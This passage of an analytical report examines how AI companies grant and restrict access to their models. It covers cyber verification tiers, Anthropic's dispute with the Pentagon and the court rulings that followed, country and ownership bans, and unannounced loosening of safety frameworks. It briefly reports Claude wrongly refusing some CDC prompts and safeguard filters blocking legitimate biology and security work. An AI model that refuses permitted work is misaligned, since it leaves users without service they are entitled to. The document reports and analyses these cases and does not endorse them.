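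Tiers also let a company release a model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company began with a very broad filter because making it more precise first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. This choice benefited most customers and Anthropic's sales. Biologists bore much of the burden, which is a good argument for giving them a workable exception quickly.

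Relaxing safeguards for approved users depends on whether vetting can tell defenders from attackers. Identity checks show who is applying, which deters people who need to stay anonymous, but they reveal little about what an employee will do after approval. Helton compares the system to the checks banks run on customers, where a bank learns what is normal for an account and monitors riskier customers more closely. The comparison supports continued monitoring after approval, but this could be difficult because authorised penetration testing looks like an attack even when everyone involved is honest. Helton isn't sure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from liability.

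### Who finds it easiest to qualify?

Established organisations got access long before others. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme for Mythos, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations across more than 15 countries. At first, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. When the three tiers took effect in October, Glasswing members moved into the top tier without needing new approval for current models.

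There was a reasonable case for starting with makers of widely used software. A flaw in their products endangers everyone who runs them, so helping the makers first can protect many smaller businesses. Those businesses still had to wait for direct access, while larger firms could search their own systems with a stronger model. The October expansion narrowed the gap considerably by opening Mythos to individuals, though only at the Defense tier.

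Small applicants sometimes get a quick answer. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and had an application approved about three hours later. Based on a small early group, the newsletter guessed that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research, credited vulnerabilities or conference talks. Those are sensible things to check, but they favour people whose employers let them publish. A capable tester whose work is all confidential may find it harder to prove their ability.

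Anthropic also decides which security firms may build on its models while selling a security product itself. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company added Mythos 5 in August 2026 to Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. It also planned to bring the model to partners' tools. Other firms can now apply to offer defensive products in which customers never direct the model or see its raw output, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Such products could give unvetted people access to Mythos, so the restriction serves safety, but it also gives Anthropic power over potential competitors.

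### The available figures

The Cyber Verification Program's help page says that high demand is slowing Red Team reviews, but it gives no numbers for applications, approvals or refusals. Without them, outsiders can't check whether small firms or foreign applicants fare worse than others with similar evidence.

Anthropic's published information about blocked work is mostly percentages. When it launched Fable 5, it expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about security or biology, so the rate for a malware analyst could be many times higher. Anthropic later reported that its revised biology filter fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Research questions still went to Opus, so a working biologist may have noticed little difference.

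When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1, it reported that cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool intervened about 60% less often per session. Part of the drop came from a decision to let Fable look for vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had restricted. The figure therefore reflects both more accurate filtering and a looser rule, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

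A biologist whose request is wrongly refused may also pay for the refusal, and then pay again for an answer from Opus. Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic explains that biology is among the categories where wrong blocks are rarest, but its help page doesn't include the rate.

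Individual grants are mostly private as well. The help page has no register of approved customers, so a software company usually can't find out whether a rival has access to Mythos with exploit development switched on. Keeping the names secret has a benefit, because a list would show criminals which accounts are worth stealing. Publishing totals by tier, country and organisation size would carry much less of that risk.

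## Who sets the limits when the customer is a government?

A government agency can negotiate the terms on which it gets looser safeguards, while security firms and biologists apply under terms the AI company has already written. In late 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions altogether. The lawsuits that followed revealed far more about a government exception than Anthropic had published.

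### Anthropic's exception for governments

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company loosen its restrictions for a government customer if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Its help page about exceptions listed five considerations: the agency's legal authorities, democratic oversight of the agency, how well Anthropic's models suited the proposed use, what safeguards would limit misuse and mistakes, and how willing the agency was to stay in dialogue with the company. These considerations are sensible, but Anthropic set no minimum standard for any of them and didn't identify who would decide whether to grant an exception.

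In December 2025, the page's only example of an exception was foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. It also limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the tiers in its safety framework, which matches a model's protections to its dangers.

The Pentagon's actual terms were looser. By January 2026, its version of the usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic may not count a lawful military operation as malicious, and it had offered intelligence analysis only as an example. But anyone who relied on the help page in December would have greatly underestimated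 what the military could do with Claude.

In June 2026, after the dispute, Anthropic's usage policy still contained the general clause, which still relied on Anthropic's own judgment. An outsider who compared the public wording over those months would have learned very little about the terms any agency had obtained.

Anthropic also had little power to enforce the restrictions it kept. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Apart from whatever Claude had been trained to refuse, Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

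### The break with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

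Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. His main concern about surveillance was that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could eventually resolve the concern about reliability, but they would make the concern about surveillance worse unless the law changed too.

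The parties also disagreed about how an exception would work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, to let the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the red lines. Michael had earlier described this as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions.

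Both descriptions could fit the same offer. Anthropic would have seen a phone line for urgent exceptions as making a strict rule more flexible, while a commander in the middle of an operation would have seen it as having to ask a supplier for permission. With an absolute ban, the commander would at least have known in advance what the model was not available for.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the provision. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

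Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal determination followed on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here."

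### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added new language on March 2. OpenAI wrote that it had asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

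| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI, after the March amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Many military and intelligence uses, subject to listed restrictions | "All lawful purposes", subject to the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased personal data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
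| Safeguards | Claude's training, plus a monitor that cannot intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates in the cloud |
| Company staff | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the government; cleared safety researchers are "in the loop" |
| Power to stop a use | No technical means after deployment | Control of the safeguards; termination if the government breaks the contract |
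| What is public | Terms described in court records | Extracts chosen by OpenAI |

OpenAI argued that its agreement had more guardrails than earlier ones, including Anthropic's, because other companies had relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings about Claude Gov partly support that criticism. A classifier that OpenAI runs can stop a forbidden request, while a contractual ban works only if the customer obeys it or the supplier discovers a violation.

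The contract's wording is narrower than OpenAI's own red lines, though. The company says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit depends partly on rules that the department writes. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, and that later changes won't loosen it. The published extracts give a date for the main weapons directive but not for phrases such as "applicable law", so the government could argue that those phrases cover later changes to the law.

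OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. Keeping models in the cloud makes them hard to use in a drone that loses its connection. It does less to prevent a cloud model from choosing targets for a weapon that stays connected, so the classifiers and the contract are still needed to prevent that use.

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the extracts include no clause that grants this or covers what happens if a classifier blocks something lawful. The department could complain that it had paid for a system it could use for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could reply that it had never promised to switch its safeguards off. The cleared staff might settle such a dispute informally, though nothing published gives them the power to halt an operation.

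Google made an agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. The evidence for its terms is weaker because it comes from press reports rather than extracts or court records. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safeguards at the government's request. If so, the government gained influence over the kind of safeguards that OpenAI says OpenAI itself controls.

Some adjustment for government customers is reasonable. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The reported promise to make adjustments doesn't settle the more important question of whether Google can decline a request it considers dangerous.

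### Would the contracts stop analysis of purchased data?

Suppose a defence agency buys phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to work out which Americans attended a series of protests. The agency hasn't intercepted a call or searched a home. US agencies have bought this kind of data without a warrant, and government lawyers could argue that analysing it is lawful too.

If the contract allowed "all lawful uses" with no other limits, that argument would probably be enough. The company could object only by showing that the analysis broke the law, and it might never learn that the analysis had happened. Amodei was worried about this gap because each record may be lawful to buy, but a model can combine millions of them into a detailed account of someone's life.

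OpenAI's original wording was somewhat stricter. It called for compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and with directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". An agency that wanted to study the protesters could argue that purchased records weren't private, or that its programme had constraints. The agency would have more trouble showing a foreign intelligence purpose, unless it claimed that a foreign government was behind the protests.

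The March amendment closes most of that gap. In it, the department says it understands the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Identifying the protesters closely fits that description. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

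The amendment leaves some harder cases unclear. The ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who searches purchased data for a foreign spy might also search thousands of Americans' records without breaching it. If a broker sells location records without names, the parties could disagree about whether the records are "identifiable" before someone matches them to home addresses. The government also has some room to argue that the amendment's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to unlawful surveillance. That reading is hard to defend because the amendment explicitly mentions purchased data, apparently to cover data that the government can lawfully buy.

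OpenAI's classifiers might catch a request to track named protesters. They would have more trouble with a table of coordinates and device numbers, because the table might not show where the data came from or whose phones it describes.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably stop the protest analysis if the analysis covered enough people. It is less clear that the ban would stop an agency from using purchased data to follow one journalist. OpenAI's amended wording may be stronger on that point than the ban, which Anthropic lost its contract defending.

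The difference between lawful and acceptable surveillance had caused friction before. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI's general usage policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might allow monitoring that the law authorised. Anthropic's policy restricted domestic surveillance, and an administration official complained that the company was making a moral judgment.

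### Should a supplier have any say?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or refuse to fund a programme, but neither can do the same to Anthropic's chief executive. Officials answer to what Bovens calls forums, which have formal powers over military decisions, while a company that sets its own red lines answers for them mostly to its board, investors and customers. If suppliers imposed different limits, the military would also have to plan operations around the views of whichever company built the software.

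This argument is also practical, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. After an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's action in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

Elections are a poor check on government uses of AI that voters don't know about, and much military and intelligence work is secret. People under surveillance may never have grounds to sue, and the law can take years to catch up with a new capability. A supplier that knows how its model fails may have good reason to keep it out of work where a failure could kill someone, as a manufacturer might refuse to certify a part for a use it wasn't designed for.

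A refusal to sell also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. It was also the department that wanted to change the contract's terms; Anthropic had not added the two restrictions halfway through.

This answer is weaker once the military depends on a product. The department allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so switching wasn't immediate. The best time for a supplier to set a limit is therefore before the customer builds its systems around the model. The answer would also be weaker if every leading developer refused the same work, because their combined decisions would limit the government almost as effectively as a law, even though no one had voted for them.

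Google reportedly withdrew from a drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. Withdrawing from a contest leaves the government with no deployed system to replace and less reason to claim that a supplier is interfering with operations. It is also easier to keep quiet, so the public may never learn which work a company has turned down or why.

Employees have also tried to influence these decisions. Google staff wrote a letter about the company's military work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion.

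### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). A federal district court in California heard the challenge to the designation under one law, Section 3252, and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

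On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in the California case, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

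The government had also backed away from Hegseth's announcement that contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an account on the law firm Wiley's website. Under the Section 3252 designation, contractors could also use a general Claude licence to write software for a military system. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

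Lin gave a final ruling on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favour. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition. The department had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

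A week after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample support for its decision. Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude that sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked.

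The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes and partly because they drew different conclusions from the same events. An Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas treated the episode as a dispute that left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection, and that the record didn't show what the executive's concern had been.

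They also disagreed about motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the department acted only when the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion's conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin noted that the private negotiations had stayed respectful and that the threats began after the dispute became public. Michael's email of March 4 fits Lin's reading, since it would be odd for the department to keep bargaining with a company whose software it truly feared. The email could also mean that the department would have stopped worrying if Anthropic had accepted its terms.

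Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the law didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't address the question of free speech. Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

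The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers on its military service whenever it chooses, which seems to give it more power to interrupt a lawful use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI accepted the department's "all lawful purposes" wording, so the department may see no reason to object. But in a dispute, the department could cite OpenAI's control over its safeguards as evidence that the company was a risk.

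On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November 2026, the case was still open and the September ruling still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

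## How do companies decide which countries and owners to serve?

People in countries that AI companies don't serve have no terms to dispute in court, as Anthropic and the Pentagon could when they disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places they support, and everyone else is excluded by default. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, the list for its API, includes Afghanistan but not China. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses the API, or offers access to it, outside those places. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make its list part of every business contract.

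Sometimes a country is missing only because the company hasn't launched there yet. In 2023, Anthropic opened its chat app to 95 countries, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* pointed out that Canada wasn't one of them. Spain and Sweden weren't either. Anthropic announced the app's EU launch the following year, in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. Other countries, such as China and Russia, are missing because the company decided not to serve them.

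Companies can also limit a single product, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. A developer that releases a model for download can't switch off foreign copies later, so it has to write any exclusion into the licence. A company could instead adapt its product to one country's laws. People there would keep access, but the product might answer some questions differently than it does elsewhere.

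### What the law compels

Sanctions, export controls and privacy orders can force a company to turn customers away. A company's country list often doesn't make clear which exclusions the law requires. Anthropic attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), but doesn't explain which risks apply to which country.

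The law's role was much clearer in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. A well-known figure had claimed on June 10 to have found one.

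The order applied to foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic ran the models on systems shared by all its customers, so separating customers by nationality was impractical. Late on Friday, June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Customers had almost no time to move their work and couldn't apply for an exception.

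Anthropic called the order disproportionate and later put new versions of Fable on general sale. Still, the episode showed that the US government could cut off foreign customers within days, even if they had carefully followed Anthropic's rules.

### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic's rule on foreign ownership was its own choice. Before September 2025, a Chinese company could get around the country list through a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere. On September 4, Anthropic barred organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

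The rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, so a Singapore business with a Chinese parent had no transition period in which to find another model. It would have needed different owners to qualify, even if it had improved its security or submitted more paperwork.

Anthropic mainly argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that employees can't easily refuse. A subsidiary abroad has the same parent, so the risk extends to it. Anthropic also worried about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities cheaply.

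Both concerns are plausible, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule. It wanted to stop these companies from using its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries, which include Anthropic itself. However, the rule also cost Anthropic sales. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that one executive, speaking to the Financial Times, estimated the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". It also reports that no other US AI company had set such a limit, and a company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to go first.

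Anthropic didn't identify who made the decision. The rule fitted a position Amodei already held. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that he had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China.

By November 2026, the policy covered people as well as companies. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026), it bars anyone physically in an unsupported region, any company registered there, and that company's employees, even in a supported country. It also bars companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake. The table applies these rules to some invented customers.

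| Customer | Eligible under the written rules? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen living in New Zealand and working for a local firm | Yes | The person's location and employer |
| The same person, working remotely for a company registered in Moscow | No | The employer |
| New Zealander visiting Moscow | Not during the visit | The person's location |
| Singapore start-up, 60% owned by a Shanghai company | No | Majority ownership |
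| Singapore start-up, 40% owned by a Shanghai company | Unclear | Whether the stake brings control |

Chains of ownership are harder to judge. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of an Australian software firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company only 36% of the Australian firm, but it controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic would probably exclude the Australian firm because of that control, although the 2025 announcement doesn't explain how to count indirect stakes. Staff at the firm may not know who owns the holding company.

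### An announcement without a change

On November 11, 2026, Telegram channels and Russian news sites reported that Anthropic would cut off employees of Russian companies the next day, even those working abroad. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's policy and found them identical.

The confusion came from an announcement Anthropic had made five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gave November 12 as the new usage policy's effective date and included a section on "clarifying" the rules about regions, so readers mistook an old rule for a new one. This was the opposite of a silent revision, because Anthropic drew attention to a policy that hadn't changed.

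The mistake was understandable. Meduza dates the rule to the previous year, but Anthropic's September 2025 announcement mentions only companies and organisations, so a programmer in Tbilisi with a Russian employer could have read it closely without realising that it might apply to them personally. The email notices Anthropic offers also cover the regions policy, but they don't help someone who missed or misunderstood the original rule.

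### Finding the customers who don't qualify

Large companies seem to have found ways around the ownership rule. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) says sources told the Financial Times that Ant had used Anthropic's coding tool "through workarounds". In mid-June, Anthropic also accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distilling its models on a massive scale.

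This evidence comes from unnamed sources and from a company accusing its competitors. If it is right, some of the companies that most worried Anthropic were still using Claude about ten months after the ownership rule took effect. Anthropic responded by increasing its efforts to detect them.

Resale makes detection harder. A model router or AI gateway passes its users' requests to models from several companies, which may know the router but not the person behind the request. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would review services that give users direct access to its models. The review requirement took effect on November 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and look into suspected violations. The review gives OpenAI a way to make resellers help enforce its country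 list, though it isn't specifically about geography.

Anthropic began checking some individual users' identities in April 2026. Using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling it without authorisation can lead to a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The Persona check is much the same as the one for individuals applying to the Cyber Verification Program.

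On October 1, Russian users began reporting that Anthropic had blocked their accounts. One was the head of e-commerce at Yandex, a large Russian technology company. Another had paid $200 a month for more than a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Users in Russia had been breaking the rules, but accepting a customer's payments for a year gives that customer some reason to expect continued access. For these customers, stricter enforcement had much the same effect as a new rule, but Anthropic didn't give them the notice it gave for its rewritten usage policy.

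### Did Anthropic ban people for their nationality?

Later that month, people outside Russia began to complain too. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand, which Anthropic supports, reported losing access immediately after uploading a Russian passport. The subscriber held a four-year visa and had renewed the subscription two days before the ban. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes similar complaints from users in Georgia and Armenia.

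Anthropic's policy doesn't mention citizenship, so a ban based on nationality alone would go beyond the published rules. The timing of the bans makes it plausible that nationality was the reason. But the evidence comes from users' own posts, and people who pass an identity check have less reason to write about it. Anthropic may also have suspected some of these accounts before it asked for a passport.

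Some holders of Chinese passports kept using Claude after their checks, which suggests there is no blanket ban on passports from unsupported countries. Another passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second check on November 12.

Anthropic may instead be treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives. That would fit Meduza's report that the bans affected people who had left Russia but lacked a residence permit elsewhere. It would also explain how someone could meet the written policy's requirements and still fail the check. The residence rule would then exclude some people because of their nationality, even though its wording hadn't changed.

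Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. A user in Georgia posted what appeared to be a letter from the company, which cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations but didn't identify any. According to the letter, staff had reviewed the automated findings. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the letter is genuine.

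Anthropic hears appeals, and its staff can look at the identity records when they review one. At least one user who uploaded a Russian passport appealed and lost, though they could still export their old chats. Users who don't know which signal counted against them can't do much to rebut it, and can't know whether a pay slip or lease proving they live in a supported country would help.

By November 12, Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures. Approval and closure rates by country of residence and type of document would show whether the Russian complaints were part of a pattern.

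### Are the exclusions worth what they cost?

The security case for exclusion is strongest for large companies. A Chinese technology company may have the engineers and computing power to copy a model's abilities, and its government can demand the results. A student in Moscow who uses Claude for coursework poses neither risk, so excluding the student does little to protect anyone unless the account actually belongs to someone else.

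If Anthropic banned a country's companies but allowed individuals, a company could try to distil a model through thousands of personal accounts. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to tell real students from fake ones, probably with even more identity checks. A country-wide ban is cruder but much easier to enforce.

Excluding a country can also be defended on human-rights grounds. Anthropic has seen state media outlets and government propaganda offices use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. Denying Claude to an authoritarian government could protect that government's critics at home and voters abroad. But Anthropic's usage policy already bans these campaigns in every country. A regional ban adds protection when Anthropic can't spot the campaign itself, but it also excludes the journalists and activists whom the government targets. Anthropic's clause on tailored contracts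 doesn't help them, since it applies only to "certain governmental customers".

Some of those people will turn to other models. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, a newspaper column about the June order, Lo (2026) argues that cutting off non-Americans only draws attention to China's open-source alternatives. A user who has downloaded one of these models can keep it whatever its developer or a government later decides. Lo's argument is a good one against excluding ordinary customers in friendly countries, because they can switch and may not come back. It is less persuasive about the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. They can already use Chinese models, so if the accusation is right, they went to some trouble to get Claude because it offered something those models didn't.

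## How are published safety commitments loosened?

Country lists and verification tiers affect particular customers, but a safety framework covers whether a company should build or release a model at all, so loosening it can also affect people who aren't customers. A company can loosen its framework by rewriting it, which leaves two versions that anyone can compare. It can also keep the wording and interpret it more narrowly.

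### Measuring what changelogs leave out

When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes an account of the changes, such as a list, a blog post or a marked-up copy. Few people compare two long documents line by line, so most readers depend on that account. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much these accounts leave out.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

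In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment in the later version and recorded whether the company had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company must disclose or what follows from a result. Rewording that kept the same force wasn't material. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

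For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone.

| Code | What a reader learns from the account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog reported that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | The commitment or its general type changed, but not how | Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence"; it had gone from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve |
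| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI weakened a promise to enable outside research and government access, and none of its twelve changelog items mentioned it |
| No account | Nothing, because the company published no account | xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with a general criterion |

A company can announce several changes together, as long as it says whether they loosen or tighten its commitments and readers can work out which passages changed. "Key improvements include refined processes" would not be enough.

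The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. It has two forms, because a partly announced change could reasonably count either way:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. The unannounced share is therefore 31%, or 67% if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced.

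One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another removed plans for security audits. The closest remaining commitment is in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, but the account of version 3.0 didn't link it to the removed plans. Anthropic only partly announced a change to when it must reassess a model. The old policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model. Anthropic announced a new reporting schedule but didn't mention that it had removed this requirement.

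Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its eight revisions, more than any other company in the study, but not for version 3.0, its largest. A marked-up copy might not have helped much, since for a complete rewrite it would mostly show old text crossed out. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to recording differences from the previous version in the changelog, and the entry for version 3.0 only calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

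### Do companies hide the changes that make them look bad?

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which 64% counted as silent under the strict measure and 30% under the lenient one. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision had the lowest strict rate, at 48%, and Microsoft's had the highest, at 86%, though it contained only 21 changes.

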